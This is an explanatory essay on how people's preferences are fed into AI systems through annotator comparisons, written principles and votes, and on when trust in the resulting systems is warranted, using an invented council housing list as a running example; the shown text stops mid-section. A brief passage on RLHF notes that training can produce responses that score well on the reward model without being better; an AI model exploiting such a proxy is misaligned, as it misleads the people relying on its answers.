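# Diverse human preferences as inputs to AI systems, and how to avoid unwarranted trust in the result

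## What are human preferences as inputs to an AI system, and when is trust in the system unwarranted?

Developers often use people's stated preferences to help determine how an AI system gives advice or makes decisions. The developer of a chatbot pays people to compare the chatbot's answers, then trains it to produce more of the kind they picked. A charity that distributes donated food asks its donors and drivers how to weigh fairness against driving distance, and builds their answers into the software that assigns deliveries. Developers work this way because the behaviour they want, such as answering helpfully or distributing food fairly, is hard to write down. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally.

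The first question is whose preferences go into an AI system and what happens to those preferences along the way. The second is how far people who use the system or live with its decisions should trust it. The questions are connected because a developer can consult thousands of people and build a system they like that still gives wrong answers.

### How preferences get into a system

For chatbots, the main source of human preferences is comparisons. A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in a text. It learns a great deal this way but does not yet answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at this early stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling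 law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. Developers first show the model many questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply at all. After that, as Coyne (2026) sets it out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the method has four steps:

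1. Annotators, the people who compare or rate a system's outputs, look at two or more candidate responses to the same prompt and rank them by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. If several annotators ranked the same responses, the developer merges their answers, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score, including responses that no annotator has seen. The score is a prediction of how highly people would rate the response.
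4. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

From the fourth step on, the reward model replaces the annotators. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. This lets developers train on far more responses than people could read. But the reward model is also the weak point, because training can produce responses that score well without being better. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

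Related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. RLHF is also now only one part of this stage of training. On some tasks, such as mathematics problems, a program can check the answer, so developers reward correct answers directly. According to Lambert, most of the recent innovation has been in this kind of training. Developers still use human preferences to train for style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

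A developer can also collect preferences as written rules. In constitutional AI, a language model compares responses in place of annotators, using a list of principles that the developer chose. Coyne describes a variant called collective constitutional AI, in which the principles are chosen by an outside body that represents the public or has some other claim to legitimacy. Its members don't need to see any responses. They agree on the wording of the principles, and the model's interpretation of that wording decides each case. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the product of combining people's preferences over principles, and that someone still has to use discretion where two principles conflict.

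The third route is a vote that sets the priorities of a system for allocating something scarce. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computational model of their own views on who should receive a donation. For each donation, every model votes by ranking the possible recipients. The Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher it stands in each ranking, then combines the rankings into a recommendation for the staff. On records of past donations, the algorithm spread food more equitably than human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently.

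The designer of an AI system chooses how much people's preferences can affect its decisions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes software that matches patients with donors. The software first finds the plans with the most transplants, and uses people's views on which patients deserve priority only to break ties between those plans. The researchers also asked which patient attributes it was acceptable to use, and most people ruled out race. In simulations, the exact weights given to patient profiles mattered little beyond how they ranked the profiles. This was a proof of concept, and the paper calls for doctors, policy-makers and participants in the exchange to be involved before anyone uses such weights on real patients.

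### An invented example: a council's housing list

Suppose a town council has more applicants for social housing than homes, and it buys a system to rank them. The system has to predict how likely each applicant is to become homeless within six months, which is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet. It also has to weigh families with children against people who have waited for years, which is a question of value that the council's files can't settle. So the council surveys residents and turns their answers into points: one for each percentage point of predicted risk, 20 for having children, and three for each year on the list.

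One applicant, a mother of two, has waited one year, and her predicted risk of homelessness is 30%. Another, a single man, has waited nine years, and his predicted risk is 10%. She scores 53 (30 + 20 + 3) and he scores 37 (10 + 27), so she gets the next flat.

If the residents actually valued waiting twice as highly, at six points a year, he would have come first by 64 to 56. He would also have come first under the original points if the system had overstated her risk and the true figure was 10%, because her score would then drop to 33. Either mistake would give the flat to the wrong person, and neither would be visible in the ranking. Another survey might reveal the mistake about waiting, but it wouldn't reveal the one in the prediction.

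### Preference, judgement and perspective

Residents who fill in the council's survey may be giving it different kinds of input. Some state a preference, which is what the speaker wants, such as "I want a flat near my mother's". Others make a judgement about what is right, such as "families should come before people who have waited longer", or about what is true, such as "most people who lose a tenancy here find another within a month". Others offer a perspective, which is what a person's position lets them notice. For example, someone who spent last winter on friends' sofas may know that people in that situation never appear in the council's homelessness records.

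Coyne draws a related distinction between three roles annotators may have. They may extend the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time for, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes, in which case it would be irrational to ignore them. Or they may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature, so that their choice counts because of whom they represent, whether or not there is a correct answer.

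This affects whom developers should ask and how they should interpret disagreement. To check whether a chatbot has the dose of a medicine right, a developer wants people who know about medicines, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Whether a song lyric is offensive is a question for a cross-section of the community, and disagreement there shows how people's views differ. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the public on whether a chatbot should take a position in a political controversy.

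When the goal is to gather perspectives, a wide range of people in the sample matters more than correct proportions. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A group that makes up 1% of the town will hardly change an average, but it may include the only people who can point out the gap in the records.

In practice, people are often asked for their preferences without being told whose standards to apply. OpenAI told the annotators of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could take this as a request for company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. The recorded choice doesn't show which interpretation the annotator used.

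### Trust, reliance and what makes trust warranted

Suppose the council's ranking goes to a housing officer, who can follow it or overrule it. Her trust in the system is her attitude towards it, while her reliance on it is what she does, such as offering the flat to the person at the top of the list. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as the officer might if she has 200 files and one afternoon. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on a system to save effort or to find out what it can do.

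Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six nonexistent cases generated by a language model. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. People may do this because they overrate their own ability or have seen the machine make a mistake, and researchers call this habit algorithm aversion. An officer who rejects every ranking never overrelies, but she loses the benefit of the correct ones. If she instead accepts every ranking from a fairly accurate system, she will have a good record overall but will also accept all of its errors. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve the term appropriate reliance for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

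*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines when trust in an AI system is warranted. Under its definition, a person can trust a system only if they have something to lose. They must also trust it to do something specific, such as predict correctly or avoid discriminating by race, which the paper calls a contract. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it, and trust is warranted only if that trustworthiness causes it.

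Their example of unwarranted trust is a user won over by a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both polished interfaces and accurate models, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If someone made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust the system as much as before. They compare warranted trust to patients' trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. If her diagnoses had been worse, her record would be worse too, and her patients would trust her less. A user's trust can also be warranted if it comes from following how a system reaches its answers and finding the reasoning sound. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's actual failings cause it.

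Under this definition, a user can have unwarranted trust in an excellent system, an odd consequence that Jacovi and colleagues accept. The trust does no damage while the system stays excellent, but it would not fall if the next version were worse. Their proposed test is roughly to measure how much people trust a system, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The test is probably hard to run on users in a short experiment, because they need time and some feedback to notice that a system has changed.

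It also needs a right answer to measure the system against. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker who asks an AI tool for advice at a fork in the trail as a storm comes in. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the tool about distance, but that is very weak evidence that he decided well. The council's risk predictions can be checked against a right answer, as the length of the path can, but its choice between families and long waits has no such answer. The most that anyone can check there is whether the points follow what residents said.

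### Where the housing system can go wrong

The council may ask the wrong people. If it surveys housing officers, charities and homeowners but not applicants, it will learn a good deal but miss what applicants know. Something similar happened in Allegheny County, which in August 2016 introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds from the official documents that the "external stakeholders" the county consulted were agency leaders and staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents do not include what researchers had heard from affected families as an input to the design. Advocacy groups may have spoken for some of the families, and documents do not record every conversation, but neither point shows that the county asked the families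 themselves. Consulting more widely would directly address this failure.

Asking more people does much less to fix a bad method of combining their answers. Say that 60 of 100 respondents lean slightly towards families, while the other 40, most of them on the list for years, care intensely about waiting time. A majority vote records only that families won. If the council asks another thousand people and they split the same way, it gets the same result with more confidence. RLHF can lose the same information less noticeably, because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the standard method treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of a single shared view. A different rule for combining the answers would help, and the council has to choose one.

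The formula also scores cases that the survey never covered. Suppose a woman with no children leaves a violent partner and applies for housing two weeks later. Nobody asked residents about her situation, but the formula still gives her a score, with no points for children and almost none for waiting. Halpern and colleagues list three such extrapolations in chatbot training: from the responses that annotators saw to new ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else. The council can ask residents about the new case, but only if somebody notices that it is new.

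Last, the risk predictions may be wrong. If the council trained the system on its own records, and those records omit people sleeping on friends' sofas, the system will tend to understate their risk, however many residents approve of the points. Consultation can still help, because a resident with the right perspective can point out where the records are incomplete. But she can't tell the council how far off the predictions are. To measure that, the council has to compare the predictions with what later happened to applicants. This is difficult because a person who gets a flat doesn't become homeless, so the council can't tell whether they would have without it.

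A resident who took part in the survey may well trust the ranking more because of it. Her trust that the points reflect what residents said could be warranted, if the council used the answers faithfully and she would have noticed if it had not. But she learned nothing about the predictions by taking part. If her trust in the ranking comes from the survey, it would stay the same even if the council replaced the predictions with random numbers.

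## Why consult many different people?

Supporters of wide consultation think it is worthwhile even though surveying a thousand residents takes a council time and money and may not improve the risk predictions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They expect wide consultation to make AI systems fairer, make feedback on factual questions more accurate, and win the systems broader acceptance. Fairness and accuracy are better reasons than acceptance, since people can accept a bad system. Wide consultation is also useful because some harms are visible mainly to the people who suffer them, and because no developer knows for certain which values are right.

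### Are larger groups more accurate?

The classic argument that consulting more people improves accuracy is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

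For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the formula is:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. In the same way, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time will often come up mostly tails in 11 tosses, but rarely in 101.

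The same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate when voters do worse than chance. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time in a group of 11 and about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Suppose residents use the council's records to judge whether particular applicants will lose their homes. The records are a fair guide for three-quarters of the applicants, and each resident judges those cases correctly 70% of the time. The records are misleading for the rest, where each resident is right only 30% of the time. Each resident is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority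 vote of 11 is now right about 71% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 75%. Asking a million residents would not improve on 75%, because most of them would misjudge the same quarter of the applicants. A bias shared by annotators similarly limits what a developer can learn by hiring more of them.

The jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so it is consistent with some people's objection that nobody settles facts by voting. The vote is only evidence about the answer, and there is often better evidence. A reference book, for example, is better evidence of the right dose of a medicine than a panel's vote.

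### Averages and the value of different errors

Another result applies when the answer is a number. Say three residents guess how many people in town are sleeping on friends' sofas. They guess 40, 60 and 80, and the true number is 55. Their average is 60, which is off by 5, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The residents' own squared errors are 225, 25 and 625, which average 291.7. The variance of the guesses, which is their average squared distance from their own mean, is 266.7. The diversity prediction theorem states that these quantities always fit together in the same way:

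crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance

25 = 291.7 − 266.7

Since variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can be larger than the best member's, however, and in this example the crowd did only as well as its best member, the resident who guessed 60.

In the theorem, diversity and average individual error tend to move together. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) is therefore misleading in concluding that diversity matters just as much as accurate individual models when a group makes a prediction. If the outer guesses had been 20 and 100, the variance would have risen to 1,066.7 and the average individual error to 1,091.7, but the crowd's error would still have been 25. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) likewise argues that ability and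 diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. The crowd benefits when individual errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. If all three residents had overlooked the same 20 people, they would have guessed 20, 40 and 60. The guesses would have been just as diverse as the original ones, but the crowd's squared error would have been 225.

### Does diversity beat ability?

A bolder claim is that a diverse group can do better than a group of the best individuals. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page supported it with a computer simulation and a theorem.

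Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Each problem is a loop of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100, where a higher point is a better answer. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries them in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. In a team, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 random problems, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. Page's explanation is that the best solvers tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

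The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, because it needs an extra assumption that no two answers are equally good. She argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, some other solver can make progress. It follows almost at once that all the solvers together always succeed and that copies of any single solver sometimes fail.

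Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six solvers, so it will find the best answer. A team of the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver, so it will fail wherever that solver fails. The random team does better because it includes all six solvers, including the best one. This has little bearing on hiring, since job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

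Her criticism of the simulation was less successful. She found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random team, and concluded that randomness explained the result. Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. But they identify another weakness in the simulation. Doing well on one random landscape does not predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When they gave nearby points similar heights, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also replicates the models, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

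The theorem has a more basic limit for consultation about AI. It assumes that every solver ranks the possible answers identically, as Romaniega's list of its assumptions shows. It therefore does not cover people who disagree about which outcome is better, such as residents who would prioritise families and others who would prioritise people who have waited a long time.

The objection that experts know more is strong when the question is factual. One expert who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as the majority vote of 40 independent people who are each right 60% of the time. If that expert and two such people decide by majority vote, accuracy falls from 90% to 79%. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which ability tended to matter more on hard technical problems, and diversity more in estimating quantities.

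Experts often share training and sources, so they can share errors too. It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a rule excluding people without a degree might remove some of the most competent people. These points don't justify letting the public predict homelessness if the council has a tested statistical model. But a statistician who predicts homelessness well has no special knowledge of how much nine years of waiting should count.

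### Harms that most people don't notice

A group can be accurate on most questions and still be badly wrong about harms to a few of its members. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss annotators who judge whether material is harmful. If most of them don't recognise antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, the majority will label them harmless, and a system trained on the labels will almost certainly cause harm. Suppose one annotator in ten recognises a trope. A panel of ten will vote about nine to one that the text is fine, and a panel of a thousand from the same population will vote about 900 to 100. Under the jury theorem, when voters do worse than chance, a larger panel makes the error more certain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, like the standpoint epistemologists whom Coyne cites, expect the people most affected by a harm to know most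 about it.

A lone dissenter may disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. This is a good reason to keep the dissenting answers, but it doesn't show that the dissenters had noticed a harm, since annotators also disagree about an answer's tone or length.

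People who suffer a harm can also be wrong about its cause. An applicant who gets a low score may blame her postcode when the real reason is a missing form. And some harms can't be noticed by anyone who suffers them. If the council's system slightly underrates the risk of every applicant under 25, no applicant can tell from her own score, and the error will show up only when someone compares scores with outcomes.

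### The claims of people affected by a decision

Even if a panel of experts could choose better points for the housing system than residents would, residents might complain that nobody had asked them, and many political philosophers would think they had a case. On one view that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, it is unfair to exclude people from a democratic decision even if they are incompetent beyond reasonable doubt, because everyone has a right to an equal opportunity for influence. The philosopher David Estlund is more cautious. He accepts that some people are more competent than others, but holds that nobody can identify the more competent ones with enough certainty to justify their rule to everyone else.

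Conitzer and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. They hold that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system will affect. Small children and animals would need others to represent them.

This argument doesn't depend on consultation producing a better system. It does seem stronger when more is at stake and when people can't go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can often use another one, but a person who needs a council flat usually can't choose which council's software ranks her. The argument also leaves open how much influence each person should have. Homeowners and applicants both have some interest in the housing list, but applicants have far more to lose, and if everyone has one vote, the homeowners may outvote them.

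Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to favour those with more at stake. A developer could choose annotators from the people a harm affects most directly or, where disagreement is serious, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The second rule protects a vulnerable minority, but it would also protect a bigot who strongly objects to living near foreigners. They also mention contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. This standard would exclude the bigot's objection, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable.

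### Uncertainty about values

The council can't look up how many points a child is worth. If there is a right answer, the council's staff are unlikely to find it reliably by themselves, partly because people who work together tend to have similar backgrounds and overlook the same considerations. If there is no right answer, the staff can't appeal to expertise, so they need another justification for imposing their view. Either way, they have a reason to consult people whose moral outlook differs from their own.

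According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the jury theorem applies to values only if there is a correct answer of some kind, though this need not be a moral truth independent of what people think. A standard that a society had constructed before the vote would be enough. People must also be told whether to give a preference or a judgement, since a resident without children might think it fair for families to come first but not want that.

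Even then, people can share moral errors. Residents who grew up with the same schools, newspapers and prejudices may almost all agree and still be wrong, as large majorities once were about whether women should vote. Uncertainty about values is therefore a better argument for asking people for their reasons and keeping the points easy to change than for treating the average answer as correct.

### Are preferences the right thing to collect?

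People's stated preferences can have flaws that a larger sample won't fix. Some preferences are uninformed, as when a resident wants long waits to count most because she wrongly believes that a separate scheme houses families. Others are adaptive, meaning that people have lowered their hopes to fit what they expect to get. A man who has spent nine years on the waiting list may say that a damp flat would suit him. Still others are prejudiced, as when residents want people born abroad to go last.

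The council can partly correct for these problems. It can give residents the facts before it asks them, or try to work out what they would want if they knew more. This helps the first resident, but probably not the man on the list, who already knows what a dry flat is like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people's preferences adapt to oppressive conditions, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. To guard against prejudice, the council can forbid certain criteria before it counts any answers. Most people in the kidney exchange study ruled out race themselves, but a council can't rely on every public to do so.

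These remedies count a preference only after it has passed tests for information and fairness, so the result depends heavily on the standards behind those tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and argue that preferences should not be the target of AI alignment at all. They think people construct their preferences from values and reasons, most of which are missing from a record of choices.

Some options are hard to compare, and a reward model cannot represent this. For example, a resident may be unable to say whether a mother of two or a man who has waited nine years should get a flat. If she thought their claims were exactly equal, she would choose the man once he had waited another month. But she may be just as unsure then, which suggests that she never considered the claims equal. A reward model gives every option a score on a single scale, so it must score the two claims equally or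 score one higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preference data usually record how well annotators think each response meets a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than what annotators want for themselves. The distinction can change the result. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether the chatbot should do so once the interests of copyright holders count as well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that RLHF and direct preference optimisation train a model on a snapshot of preferences, which doesn't update as users and the world change.

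They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would respect a user's values, would not pretend to know the best option in a hard choice, and might refuse to help harm someone else.

This argument against treating preferences as the final goal is persuasive, but it doesn't justify consulting fewer people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still regard preferences as information about what people care about, and they accept reward-based training for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily trade one value against another. Their proposal also has to deal with disagreement, because people will differ over what a good assistant should refuse to do, and negotiating a standard means collecting their views and reconciling them somehow.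 The paper is a philosophical argument with a research agenda, so it leaves open whether systems built this way would work better.

### Matching the consultation to the reason for it

*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that different concepts of diversity often go with different reasons for valuing it, and that ignoring this leads to unjustified conclusions. The same applies to consultation. For the housing system, each reason points to different people and different questions:

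| Reason to consult | Whom to ask | What to ask | What to do with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People with relevant knowledge from separate sources | A question of fact, such as how many people are sleeping on sofas | Combine them, then check them against outcomes |
| Unnoticed harms | People most exposed to the harm, however few | Open questions about what the system gets wrong | Investigate each credible report |
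| Fairness | Everyone affected, or a sample that represents them | How the system should set priorities | Give them real influence over the points |
| Uncertainty about values | People with different moral outlooks | What they think is right, and why | Look for missed considerations and keep the points open to revision |

One survey will rarely do all of this. A random sample of 100 residents may be a reasonable way to choose the points, but it has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the town. To find out whom its records leave out, the council would do better to send someone to ask at the local food bank.

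## Whose preferences are collected, and what are people asked?

A popular chatbot has users in most countries, but its developer learns what people prefer from a far smaller group of annotators. The developer chooses the annotators and the responses they see, and both choices affect what the chatbot learns. It also matters whether the annotators would give the same answers a week later.

### Who the annotators are

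Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to collect preferences from a wider group of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something that people around them disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations.

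The researchers tried to get a varied sample. In the UK and the US, they matched participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many online workers would not dominate the sample. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and they all spoke English. This is partly because they came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, so anyone who doesn't do such tasks, or can't do them in English, could not take part.

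People in different places preferred different models. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because participants chose their own subjects, and their choices varied with who they were. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A model can therefore do badly in a region because of what people there talk about. The rankings were also noisy, and a random sample of 100 participants was too small to tell the top ten models apart reliably.

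Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate what happens when a few people choose for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the rest of the population. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. All-male groups tended to pick models that women and non-binary people liked less.

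In the US sample, groups of 100 white participants picked models that earned higher average ratings across the whole population than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel and overlooked this disadvantage.

No panel could have picked a model that most people wanted. In the US sample, people preferred the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others chosen at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but a majority still preferred another model.

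The rankings have little value today because all 21 models are out of date and the researchers told them to keep their answers to about 50 words. The simulation's results are more likely to remain valid because they depend on how much people disagree, not on which models were available in 2023.

### Training on one group's ratings

PRISM's participants judged finished models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on different groups' ratings to see how the models would change. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a small model without safety filtering, so some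 were likely to be offensive. Every group rated responses from the same pool, so differences in topic can't explain the results as they might in PRISM.

Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, and the gaps on the five-point scale would look smaller. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a good deal, so there was no single female or conservative view for a model to learn. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group.

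The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar.

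The experiment shows that a developer who changes the annotators will get a somewhat different model, at least for conversations about gender in two rich countries. It doesn't show that women, liberals and White people make better annotators, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results by a particular standard of emotional awareness. Its judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but conservative and Black participants had applied a different standard to the original responses, and they might also choose a different trained model as the best.

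The form of the question mattered about as much as the choice of group. Training on five-point toxicity ratings lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242. When the researchers reduced the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, the score fell by only 0.198. When they replaced several people's ratings of a response with the majority's rating, it fell by even less, 0.158.

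PRISM used a slider because it can record how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a choice between two answers can't. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more thought, which adds noise, and that one person's 80 may be another person's 60.

### What developers disclose about their annotators

It is usually hard to find out whose preferences shaped a particular chatbot. Xu and colleagues report that most developers of language models disclose little about how they recruit or train annotators. They cite a 2025 analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped covering the subject after 2022.

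The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose, including about the labour behind their data. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), every company in the first edition, in October 2023, was opaque about this labour. By the second edition, in May 2024, several companies had clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. This doesn't settle whose preferences their models learned. If a company uses one language model to compare another's responses, the model doing the comparing probably got its standards from annotators whom another company hired.

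Academic papers are more open, but they often omit information readers need to judge the annotations. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the researchers' final answers about 80% of the time, about as often as two researchers agreed with each other. The papers disclosed how they recruited annotators for 90% of tasks, but mentioned annotators' training, or lack of it, for only 19% and their language proficiency for only 24%.

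Only 34% of tasks came with published guidelines, so readers often can't tell whose standards the annotators applied. Researchers may have taken steps that they didn't report. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model tended to disclose less than papers that used them to build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", so disclosure rates may be lower across the field.

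Some projects can't describe their annotators because they never collect information about them. The French government runs a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Users don't need an account and aren't paid. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that by February 2026 the site had collected over 250,000 votes, and that about 89% of its data was in French. In one large open dataset of chatbot conversations, the French share was 1.5%.

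Open access is probably one reason for the site's popularity, but it also means that nobody knows how closely the voters resemble the French public. Almost a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect heavy use in schools. A developer could learn a lot from these votes about which answers read well in French, but they are much weaker evidence of what French people as a whole want from a chatbot.

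### What annotators get to choose from

An annotator can choose only among the responses on the screen. Suppose a religious woman tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss and would like an answer that draws on her faith. If all four candidate responses are secular, she may pick the warmest one. The reward model will then learn that she likes warmth, but nothing about religion. The Bradley–Terry model can't correct this, because it learns from differences between the compared responses, and all of these were secular. Recruiting more religious annotators wouldn't help if they also saw only secular responses.

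The example of the loss comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. They tested whether chatbots' answers are as uniform as the example assumes. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in samples that matched the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

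Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. A participant's score on each scale was the average of the responses they chose, with 0 at the traditional or survival end and 1 at the secular-rational or self-expression end. In every country most people scored near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values.

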